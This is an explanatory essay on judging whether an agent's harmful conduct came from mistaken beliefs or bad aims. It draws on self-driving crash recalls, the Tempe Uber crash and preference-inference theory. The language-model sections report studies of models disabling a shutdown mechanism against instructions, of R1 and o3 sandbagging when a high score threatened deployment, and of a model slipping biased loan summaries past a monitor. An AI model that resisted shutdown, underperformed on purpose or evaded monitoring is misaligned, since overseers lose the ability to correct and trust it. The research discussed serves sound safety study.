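The state has to contain everything her choice depends on, including what she has noticed and where she is going. Otherwise the probabilities can be right on average but badly wrong for her.

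A pedestrian may also respond to the car's policy, which is harder to handle than a response to its actions. Suppose people in a town know that cars of one make always yield, so half of them step out in front of these cars. If the cars never yielded and people knew it, only 5% would step out. The probability of hitting someone who steps out is 0.02 for a car that yields and 0.6 for one that doesn't.

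| Policy | Probability that someone steps out | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Never yields, and people know it | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Never yields, in a model that still uses 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

A judge who measures how often people step out in front of the real cars gets an accurate probability of 0.5. Using that probability gives a scope of agency of 0.300 − 0.010 = 0.29. The correct scope is 0.030 − 0.010 = 0.02, because people would behave differently around the other cars. To compare policies, the judge needs the right probabilities for each one, so a model checker can no longer hold a single set fixed while it searches for the most dangerous policy.

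This matters little in a single encounter with a stranger, who can react only to what she sees the car do. The simulated pedestrian likewise avoids the car based only on the car's current state, not its policy. The claim therefore holds for the case study but becomes doubtful for a fleet that drives the same streets every day.

Some questions about intent also require a model of what other agents believe, in addition to accurate probabilities. Suppose a car slows as if to let a pedestrian cross, then accelerates once she has stepped out. Judging whether the car meant to mislead her requires a model whose states record her beliefs. A model that treats her as a random event can represent a collision, but it cannot be used to define deception or measure evidence for it because it has no way to represent a false belief.

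Joint action causes a related problem. Suppose a cyclist can dodge one swerving car but not two, and two together hit him with probability 0.8. If another car happens to swerve at the same moment one time in a hundred, each car has a scope of agency of 0.008. If the cars had arranged it by radio, each could expect the other to swerve, and its scope of agency would be 0.8. A judge can include the radio message in the state, but the calculation still assesses one car at a time and cannot represent a shared aim. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions to future work and leave aside *responsibility voids*, cases in which a group should answer for an outcome that no member intended.

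### Steering behind a pedestrian

A pedestrian halfway across the road has just dropped her keys. An approaching car can steer behind her, steer ahead of her or brake. Its model is based on pedestrians in general and assigns a 95% probability that she will keep walking. Only 20% of people who have just dropped their keys keep walking, and the rest step back. The car's camera had a clear view of the keys falling, but the model doesn't account for dropped objects.

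| | If she walks on | If she steps back | On the car's model (0.95) | On the true figure (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability, steering behind | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.064 | 0.724 |
| Collision probability, steering ahead | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.180 |
| Collision probability, braking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Scope of agency | | | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Intention quotient of steering behind | | | 0 | 1 |

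The car steers behind her, she steps back for her keys, and it hits her. The car chose the safest available action according to its own model, which gives a quotient of 0, but the true figure makes that action the most dangerous one and gives a quotient of 1. The agency is above 0.5 in both cases, so a judge using the car's model would report evidence of non-intent, while a judge using the true figure would report evidence of intent. The car's sensors worked and its model of its own steering and brakes was perfect, so its only error was about what she would do next.

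The same error can hide a harmful aim. A car that aimed to hit her and expected her to keep walking would steer ahead. Calculated with the true figure, steering ahead has a quotient of (0.180 − 0.150) ÷ 0.574 = 0.05, so the judge would clear the car.

The judge's estimate also has to be quite accurate. Steering behind her counts as evidence of intent only if the true probability that she walks on is at most 28%, because above that the scope of agency falls below 0.5. If the judge's estimate of 20% comes from ten recorded cases, in two of which the person walked on, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, far too wide to establish this. Even with a hundred cases and the same proportion, the interval reaches 29%, which is still above the limit.

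The car would have done better if it had been less certain of its model of her. Steering behind her is the safest action only if the probability that she walks on is at least 0.85. If the car had allowed a 14% chance that she was one of the people who usually step back, its probability for her walking on would have been 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.845, and it would have braked. An agent that aims to avoid harm can hold a mistaken best guess about someone and still act safely, as long as it assigns enough probability to the alternatives.

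### Collisions caused by wrong predictions

Manufacturers have reported several real cases to NHTSA. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how one of the company's driverless cars ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus on 23 March 2023. The bus was articulated, with a front and a rear section joined by a hinge. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus then began to slow down. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it, so the car braked too late.

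The car could not see the front section of the bus, which is a case of partial observability, but it could see the rear section, which it hit. Its prediction about the front section overrode the evidence that the bus was slowing. Someone watching a video of the crash would see a car drive into a large, visible, slowing bus, and would have trouble finding an innocent explanation without knowing what the software had predicted. The faulty code had been in use since 12 January. Cruise updated all its cars two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 units.

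Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a case that looks even more deliberate. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured. According to Waymo, its software may wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and does not follow the towing vehicle's path. The company recalled the software on 444 vehicles.

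Two cars from one company hit the same vehicle within minutes, but the two collisions provide little more evidence that it was a target than one would. Both cars had the same software and met the same unusual combination of vehicles, so their errors were correlated, like misses in consecutive frames from one camera.

In a third case, on 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, again without injuries. NHTSA (2025) describes the defect as a wrong prediction when another vehicle slowly approaches at a right angle and stops. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 miles per hour, after which the robotaxi may be unable to avoid a collision. The recall affected up to 270 units. As with the dropped keys, a less confident forecast might have made the robotaxi slow down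 sooner.

Wrong judgements about other road users can also look like contempt for the law. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles. If a car wrongly judged that it was blocking the bus, it would have had a reason to move, but to an observer this would look like impatience with the children getting off.

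These accounts come from the manufacturers, who have an interest in describing a crash as a rare software fault. In their reports on the bus and the pickup, Cruise and Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. To check these accounts, a judge would ask for the predictions the software had stored before each collision. If the log shows that the car assigned a high probability to the bus moving on, its late braking is what one would expect of a car trying to keep its distance.

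### When the other agent is the user

A language-model agent usually needs to predict its user more than anyone else. It has to infer from a few lines of text what the user wants, and which instruction matters more when two conflict. If it guesses wrong, it may look disobedient even though it was trying to comply.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) examines a case of this. Models solving a series of mathematical problems learned that a mechanism would shut them down before they finished. Some disabled the mechanism, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. This looked like an attempt to survive, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions stated that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

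The strength of this evidence depends on how often a model that wanted to survive would also stop resisting when given the clearer instructions. If a confused model always stops, and one that wanted to survive would stop only 10% of the time, the result favours confusion by 10 to 1. But the clearer instructions are also more emphatic, so a model with a weak preference for staying in operation might still obey them. If such a model would stop 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.25 to 1. The finding is therefore strong evidence against a drive for survival that overrides everything else, but much weaker evidence against a mild one.

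DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, seems to have misread the purpose of a file it found during an arithmetic test. According to the file, which described the test, the developers would not deploy a model that got more than half the questions right and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This looked like an attempt to protect its abilities or get itself deployed.

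But in its written reasoning, R1 was often unsure whether the user wanted a high score or a low one, and it tended to treat the description of the consequences as a request to do badly. A model may learn this habit in training, where most of the files it finds are there because they matter to the task. The sandbagging largely stopped when investigators made clear that nobody was asking for a low score, without ordering R1 to do its best. This evidence suggests that R1 was trying to do what the user wanted but was wrong about what that was.

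### The dispute over o3

The same investigators made the same changes for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and its sandbagging disappeared too. At first, they wrote that confusion almost entirely explained both models' behaviour. Schoen, who had studied o3's sandbagging in much more detail, objected.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) varied the consequences of a high score. It found that o3 underperformed when a high score would stop its deployment or remove some of its abilities, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. If o3 took any statement about high scores as a request for low ones, the type of consequence should not have mattered.

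The investigators replied that confusion could still explain the pattern, because the prompt had opened by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. That sentence conflicts with a file containing a threat to withhold deployment, but not with a file containing any other kind of threat. Schoen then produced results from further versions of the prompt, each run 200 times. In many versions without the sentence, o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree when deployment or its abilities were at stake. It did not do so for any of the unrelated consequences. The investigators accepted that this answered their objection.

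The investigators and Schoen continued to disagree about the prompt changes that had removed the sandbagging. The investigators regard the effect of these changes as real evidence of confusion, because they had designed them for R1, only to clarify the user's wishes, and then applied them to o3 without adjustment. Schoen gives this evidence no weight because he expects that some change to the prompt can remove almost any misbehaviour. He also thinks that models often talk themselves into believing that the user would approve of what they want to do.

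The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Schoen holds that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's sandbagging, and that o3 did at least some of it to avoid the consequences. The investigators doubt there is strong evidence that this motive played a major role, and have withdrawn their original wording as too strong. They also could not read o3's full reasoning, though they could read R1's.

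Both sets of results would fit a model that underperforms only when it has a consequence to avoid and its instructions are vague enough for it to infer that the user might not mind.

| | Unclear what the user wants | Clear that nobody wants a low score |
|---|---|---|
| High score threatens deployment or abilities | Underperforms | Answers normally |
| High score has unrelated consequences | Answers normally | Answers normally |

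Either clarifying the instructions or changing the consequences would then remove all of the sandbagging. Each side could attribute the whole effect to its own factor, even though both factors were needed. Nobody has shown that o3 works this way, but because it might, an experiment in which bad conduct vanishes after a clarification cannot by itself rule out a bad motive. For R1, both its written reasoning and the experiments support the innocent explanation. For o3, confusion alone can't easily explain why the sandbagging depends on the consequences.

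### Keeping track of what others believe

An agent can understand what its user wants but be wrong about what the user knows. If an assistant learns that a meeting has moved and does not tell a colleague, it may be hiding the change, or it may assume the colleague has already heard.

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested how well current models distinguish such things. In one part of the study, several agents move objects around a simulated house, and each knows only what it has observed or received in messages. The model being tested reads the whole story and must report where each agent believes each object is. The last column covers beliefs that were once true but became outdated because the agent missed a change.

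| Model | Facts about the house | Who received which information | What each agent believed | Outdated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93% | 34% | 49% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 42% | 63% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 76% | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 86% | 95% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% |

All five models tracked what had happened in the house, but they differed greatly in how well they tracked that other agents had not seen it. Yin and colleagues ran each model once on each task and used different reasoning settings for different models. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 9% and 94% is large.

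These error rates affect what a judge can infer from silence, because an omission is much more suspicious in an agent that rarely loses track of what others know. Suppose an assistant that wants to hide the new meeting time never mentions it, while an honest one stays silent only if it wrongly thinks the colleague knows. If the honest assistant made this mistake as often as Claude made errors about outdated beliefs, 36% of the time, silence would be about 2.8 times as likely from the concealing assistant as from the honest one. With Gemini's error rate of about 6%, it would be about 18 times as likely. A real judge would need error rates from work like the assistant's own, since rates measured in a simulated house may not apply to an office, and some errors about beliefs would not lead to silence.

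In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked nine of their ten models to list the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories, and used the tenth, GPT-5, to mark the lists. The nine were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out which character knew them. When the researchers supplied the beliefs and asked whether each was private, shared or public, the ten models were right between 56% and 75% of the time. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly while saying that a character knew about an event that happened while that character was absent. The scores for listing beliefs are rough because they depend on the marker. Replacing GPT-5 with another model raised them by 14 to 19 points, but hardly changed the order of the models.

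A high score can also come from ignoring other people's perspectives. In a second task, Yin and colleagues gave five agents different information about one another's calendars and asked what each believed. When only some agents had heard about a change, giving the true calendars as everyone's beliefs would have got 98.5% of the individual entries right, but none of the entries where an agent's belief was outdated.

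The calendar task also showed that knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge are separate abilities. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 reported all 455 sets of beliefs correctly but planned the best meeting schedule from each agent's point of view in only 309 of the 455 cases. Most of those cases are weak tests of perspective-taking, because a plan based on the true calendars would usually have counted as correct too. In the 19 cases where it would not have, Gemini was right every time, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol were right 10 times each.

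The gap between answering questions about other agents and completing tasks was clearest in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B. When Yin and colleagues told it what each agent believed, it correctly answered all 218 questions about where an agent would look for an object, but with the same help it completed only 8 of 40 household tasks. Investigators who ask a model after an incident what the user knew may therefore get a correct answer that had no influence on what the model did.

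## Several sources at once

Suppose a car doesn't brake and hits a woman crossing the road. It may have been trying to avoid people but believed the road was empty, or it may have detected her and not tried to avoid her. In a real crash, any of the five sources of uncertainty could have produced the false belief, and more than one may have contributed.

### Belief and concern

Let p be the probability the car gives to someone being in its path, and w the loss it assigns to a collision. Braking lowers the collision probability by 0.65 if she is there, as in the example with the truck, and the delay is a loss of 10. The car brakes if

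p × 0.65 × w > 10

| Car | p | w | p × 0.65 × w | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, sees her | 1 | 1,000 | 650 | Brakes |
| Careful, thinks the road is almost certainly empty | 0.01 | 1,000 | 6.5 | Keeps speed |
| Sees her, hardly cares | 1 | 10 | 6.5 | Keeps speed |

Only the product of p and w affects the decision, and it is the same for the last two cars. Both would brake if the penalty for delay were below 6.5, so a judge can't tell them apart by watching how they behave when they are in more or less of a hurry. The judge has to change the cars' beliefs while their concern stays the same, for instance by testing both with a pedestrian they are certain to detect. But then the judge needs to know what the cars detect, which their conduct alone does not reveal.

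The problem is not limited to cars. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist looks for a goal, and an environment the system might believe it is in, that would make its behaviour the best way to reach that goal. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that the system will reach whatever it does. Most systems have many interpretations, and a different goal usually comes with different beliefs.

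Beliefs inferred from conduct can also be misleading when the goal is known. McGregor and colleagues consider an agent that tries to succeed at least once and may not find out whether it has. They show that it acts as if it had learned that it has not succeeded yet. Suppose a drone is dropping food to a lost hiker, who is in the north valley with probability 0.6 and in the south valley with probability 0.4. A drop in the right valley reaches her half the time, and the drone cannot see whether it did. After one drop in the north, the probability that she is there and still without food is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the south, so the second drop should go south. The drone still gives the north a probability of 0.6, but another drop there would be wasted if the first one reached her. A judge who sees the drone go south might wrongly infer that it now thinks she is there.

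### Three planners with the same policy

The softmax rule assumes that an agent pursues its goal well, apart from random errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. The paper is about inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a policy.

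This model divides the agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would give no new information.

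"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner, meaning a map from reward functions to policies, produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. An observer therefore cannot rule out any goal from an agent's behaviour without assuming something about its planner.

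Three simple pairs fit every policy. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to the action the agent takes in each state and 0 to all others.

| Planner | How it picks an action | Reward function that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the highest immediate reward | R_π |
| Anti-rational | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −R_π |
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere |

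A car that brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead can be interpreted in three ways. It may want to brake and succeed, want to avoid braking and always fail, or want nothing and brake by reflex. All three interpretations predict the same behaviour in all conditions.

Nobody would take these readings seriously in an investigation, but the same method works on a realistic one. If the correct account of the car is that it values pedestrians' safety and plans competently, reversing both parts gives a car that wants to hit pedestrians and consistently chooses the worst way of doing it. This account also fits the policy exactly.

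An engineer who has to act on the inferred goal cannot rule out a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the engineer adopts, some reward function remains possible under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy would.

### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as *Occam's razor*. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument has four steps:

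1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a pair that fits can hardly be simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are close to the minimum.
3. Reversing a planner and its reward function takes only two minus signs, so a realistic account and its opposite are about equally simple.
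4. An account that people would find reasonable has to describe the agent's particular biases, which makes it longer than the three pairs.

The first three steps are proofs, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. To support it, the paper cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

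The third step is a little weaker than it sounds. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed account is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable than the original, which many judges would consider decisive. But the choice of programming language can change which of the two is shorter, and the objection from simplicity does not apply to the three degenerate pairs.

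Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs, but should still allow pairs that use one of the three in some states and another in the rest.

People can judge one another's aims, and they often agree. The paper concludes that they must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Someone judging a self-driving car's intent can reasonably assume that its engineers did not write a planner that always picks the worst action. That assumption needs more support when an agent learned its whole policy from data, because nobody wrote a planner for it.

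Even if we exclude absurd planners, an agent's intent can remain uncertain because the agent may hold false or different beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. That hand is improbable, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which is rational under either of two opposite goals. She may want the money and expect to win, having judged Bob's hand from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, having judged his hand from his manner.

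### Small errors in the assumed planner

In practice, a judge will assume that the agent plans in a particular way, and the assumption will be slightly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that a softmax model can fail to describe people, whose mistakes are often systematic.

A small error can badly mislead a judge who has plenty of data. Suppose a judge wants to know whether a car cares about pedestrians, and counts how often it passes close to them when it has room to keep away. The judge assumes that a careful car does this 10% of the time and an indifferent one 20%. The car is in fact careful, but its planner slightly overestimates the width of gaps, so it passes close 16% of the time.

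After 100 passes, 16 of them close, the likelihood ratio is (0.2 ÷ 0.1)¹⁶ × (0.8 ÷ 0.9)⁸⁴, or 3.3 to 1 in favour of indifference. After 1,000 passes at the same rate, it is about 157,000 to 1. Neither assumed rate is right, but the evidence increasingly favours whichever is the better fit. Under these assumptions, any car that passes close more than about 14.5% of the time will eventually look indifferent. The judge would do better to include a third possibility, a careful car with a flawed planner, even without knowing exactly what the flaw is.

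### Language models

Someone judging a car's intent usually has some idea of what its beliefs would be about, such as the position of a pedestrian. With a language model, it can be unclear what the model believes or wants, and whether "believes" and "wants" apply to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem for *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to achieve a goal by causing someone to hold a false belief. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. Labelling the examples requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which the paper describes as difficult at best and possibly underdetermined.

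Suppose a meeting has moved from two o'clock to three. An honest assistant that missed the change will say two, and so will a deceptive one that knows about it. A deceptive assistant that missed the change may say three, which happens to be true. A researcher who judges honesty by whether the answers are true will therefore label the honest assistant deceptive and the deceptive assistant that missed the change honest.

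Researchers often try to produce clear cases of deception by using prompts that encourage a model to lie. Smith and colleagues argue that this can go wrong in two ways. The model may take the prompt as an invitation to play a role, without intending to mislead anyone. Or the prompt may change what the model believes, so that it contradicts an earlier answer while being honest both times.

A third difficulty is that an agent can mislead people without modelling what they think. The paper contrasts an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. It applies this distinction to an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries.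 The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may simply have acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say this would need further investigation.

### Five faults and one failure to brake

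Uncertainty about planners is hard to put into numbers, but the combined effect of known faults is not. Suppose a careful car always brakes for a pedestrian unless something goes wrong, and that five independent faults can each stop it from braking:

- Sensor error: 10%
- Partial observability: 5%
- Abstraction: 5%
- An inaccurate model of the pedestrian: 3%
- Bounded computation: 2%

The car brakes only if none of the five sources causes a failure. The probability of that is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.772, so the car fails to brake 22.8% of the time. A car that aims at pedestrians fails to brake at most 100% of the time, so a failure is at most 1 ÷ 0.228 = 4.4 times as likely with that aim as without it. If 1 car in 10,000 aims at pedestrians, the probability of intent after the crash is at most about 0.04%.

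Any one of the five faults is enough to explain the action without intent. A judge who considers them one at a time can easily dismiss each as improbable and wrongly conclude that only intent is left. Multiplying the five probabilities is a worse mistake, because the result, 1 in 6.7 million, is the probability that all five faults occur together.

The total failure rate does not depend much on whether the faults are independent. If the faults never occur together, the car fails 25% of the time and the ratio is 4 to 1. If the rarer faults occur only when the sensor fails, the car fails 10% of the time and the ratio is 10 to 1. Every other pattern gives values between these. Dependence matters far more when a judge counts repeated failures, as with the misses in consecutive camera frames.

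Ruling out faults strengthens the evidence, slowly at first:

| Faults still possible | Probability that a careful car does not brake | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 23% | 4.4 |
| All except sensor error | 14% | 7.0 |
| Abstraction, model of the pedestrian, computation | 9.7% | 10 |
| Model of the pedestrian, computation | 4.9% | 20 |
| Computation | 2% | 50 |

If the investigator then rules out the last fault too, the calculated ratio becomes infinite, which shows only that the list of faults was incomplete. An overlooked fault with a probability of 1% would keep the ratio at 100 to 1.

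This calculation treats each fault as sufficient on its own. Faults can also cause harm together when none would have done so alone. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop, and has a pedestrian 45 metres ahead. It can lose one second and still stop in time. Its detector, its prediction software and its planner each lose 0.4 seconds. Any two of these delays would use up 16 metres and leave enough room to stop, but all three use up 24, and the car hits the pedestrian at 8 metres per second. Removing any one delay would have prevented the collision, so three experts could each correctly name a different cause.

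### The Tempe crash

The crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was of this second kind. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the software's logs to reconstruct what it did in the seconds before the crash. The car was using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

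| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Continued, slowing slightly for a planned turn |
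| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

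The car detected a woman more than five seconds before impact but did not brake for her, so from outside it appeared to drive at her. The log shows that the software did not predict she would be in the car's path until the last second and a half. It then planned a path around her, which a car aiming to hit her would have had no reason to do.

The log is weaker evidence that the car gave enough weight to her safety. In the final 1.2 seconds, its software predicted a collision, but it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash. It therefore did not brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

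Four failures contributed, and Uber later changed the software for each of them.

| Failure | Likeliest source | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Sensor error | In a simulation of the crash, newer software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact |
| Each change discarded her earlier positions | Abstraction | The software keeps an object's positions when its classification changes |
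| The software had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk to assign to pedestrians | Inaccurate model of other agents | It can now assign this goal |
| The car held back emergency braking | Bounded computation, in part | It brakes at once, even if only to soften the impact |

Most of these assignments are disputable. The software reported no sensor failures, and the radar and lidar both detected her, so the changing classifications were an error in interpreting good readings. They could equally count as abstraction, because the available categories were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", and a person pushing a bicycle fits none neatly.

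Discarding the woman's earlier positions counts as abstraction under the definition used so far, because the software had received the information and dropped it. But the effect was the same as that of partial observability, because without those positions the software could not tell a woman walking across the road from an object standing in it.

The missing goal is the clearest of the four, but its effect depended on the others. According to the NTSB, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if it had tracked her movement and consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. A stable classification as a pedestrian might therefore have made up for the missing goal, and keeping her earlier positions might have made up for the unstable classification.

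The delayed braking fits the list worst. The software used the one-second delay to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path, which resembles bounded computation. But Uber introduced the delay because it worried about false alarms, so the delay was also a remedy for sensor error. The rule against braking only to soften an impact was a decision about what the car should do once it expected a crash, and was unrelated to uncertainty. The people who made that decision relied on the operator to step in.

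Removing the one-second delay would probably not have saved her by itself. The software also prevented braking from increasing by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking within this limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 to about 35 mph. The earlier failures had used up far more time. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from her and needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

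Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a favourable estimate.

These findings suggest that the company was responsible. Uber's operators had often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this, but its software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and that Uber had done too little to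 keep its operators attentive.

### Judging the people instead

If an agent's conduct can't show whether it acted on a false belief or a bad aim, the law might do better to assign liability without considering intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so where liability depends on intent, a company could escape it by having a program do what an employee used to do. They would therefore hold the people who design and use AI to *objective standards*, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

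The law can already ascribe an intention to a program or set a standard of conduct for the people responsible for it. Ayres and Balkin would take the first approach and presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The second approach asks whether the people responsible met a standard such as reasonable care. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, a court would ask whether the designers took reasonable care in training, filtering and testing the model, not whether the model acted with malice. It would treat a defective product in much the same way.

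Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law considers people's actual states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of threats had some understanding of how threatening the statements were. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear of being misunderstood. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test. This also answers the objection that English law gave up a similar presumption about foreseeable consequences in murder cases, since that presumption exposed people to conviction for something they had not meant.

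In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) object to the premise, arguing that legal intent was never simply a report on a mental state. Courts enforce contracts that one party claims to have signed as a joke, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. The law can likewise treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the people behind the program. The two papers differ little in practice, because Ayres and Balkin also ascribe intentions where the law needs them and place responsibility on people.

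There is a strong case for using objective standards to decide compensation. A court could find Uber at fault in Tempe without deciding what its software intended. A presumption of intent would reach the same result, because people crossing outside crosswalks were foreseeable, but it would oddly require the law to treat the car as intending to hit a woman it had planned to steer round.

Even after liability is settled, designers still need to know what to repair. Each change in the table of failures addresses a particular cause, and none of them would have helped if the software had recognised the woman, predicted her path correctly and given her safety no weight. A standard of reasonable care also eventually requires a diagnosis, because a court can't say what a careful designer would have done differently without knowing what went wrong. Repairs to language models depend on the cause too.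 If an assistant is wrong because it doesn't know that a meeting has moved, training it to be honest won't give it that information.

The wrong repair can also increase the danger. In the truck example, a car that could not see behind the truck had a scope of agency of 0.075, and a car that could see the pedestrian clearly had 0.75. If a careful car hit her because it could not see her, engineers should give it a better view. If the car was aiming at her, the same repair would give it ten times as much influence over whether it hits the next person.

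## Testing whether an agent was mistaken

Investigators can try a repair in a replay before anyone relies on it, so a wrong guess hurts nobody. They recreate the situation the agent faced, correct one thing it seems to have got wrong, and run the agent again to see whether it acts the same way. Suppose a faulty camera places a pedestrian two metres to the left of where she is standing, and the car swerves right and hits her. If the car was trying to avoid her, it should pass her safely in a replay that gives it her true position. If it hits her again, the camera error alone does not explain the crash.

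The same repair can also reveal an aim that the fault hid. If a car with this camera were trying to hit her, it would steer at the empty spot on the left and miss. In a replay with her true position, the car would hit her. A near miss can therefore be as worth replaying as a crash.

Counterfactual scenarios in an MDP vary the road or the weather to show more of the agent's policy, whereas a repair keeps both the same and changes only what the agent knows about them or can work out.

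### A repair for each source

| Source of uncertainty | Repair in the replay | What else the repair may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Replace the false reading with the true one | Other readings that the software calculates from it |
| Partial observability | Tell the agent the hidden fact | The fact may arrive earlier than any sensor could have delivered it |
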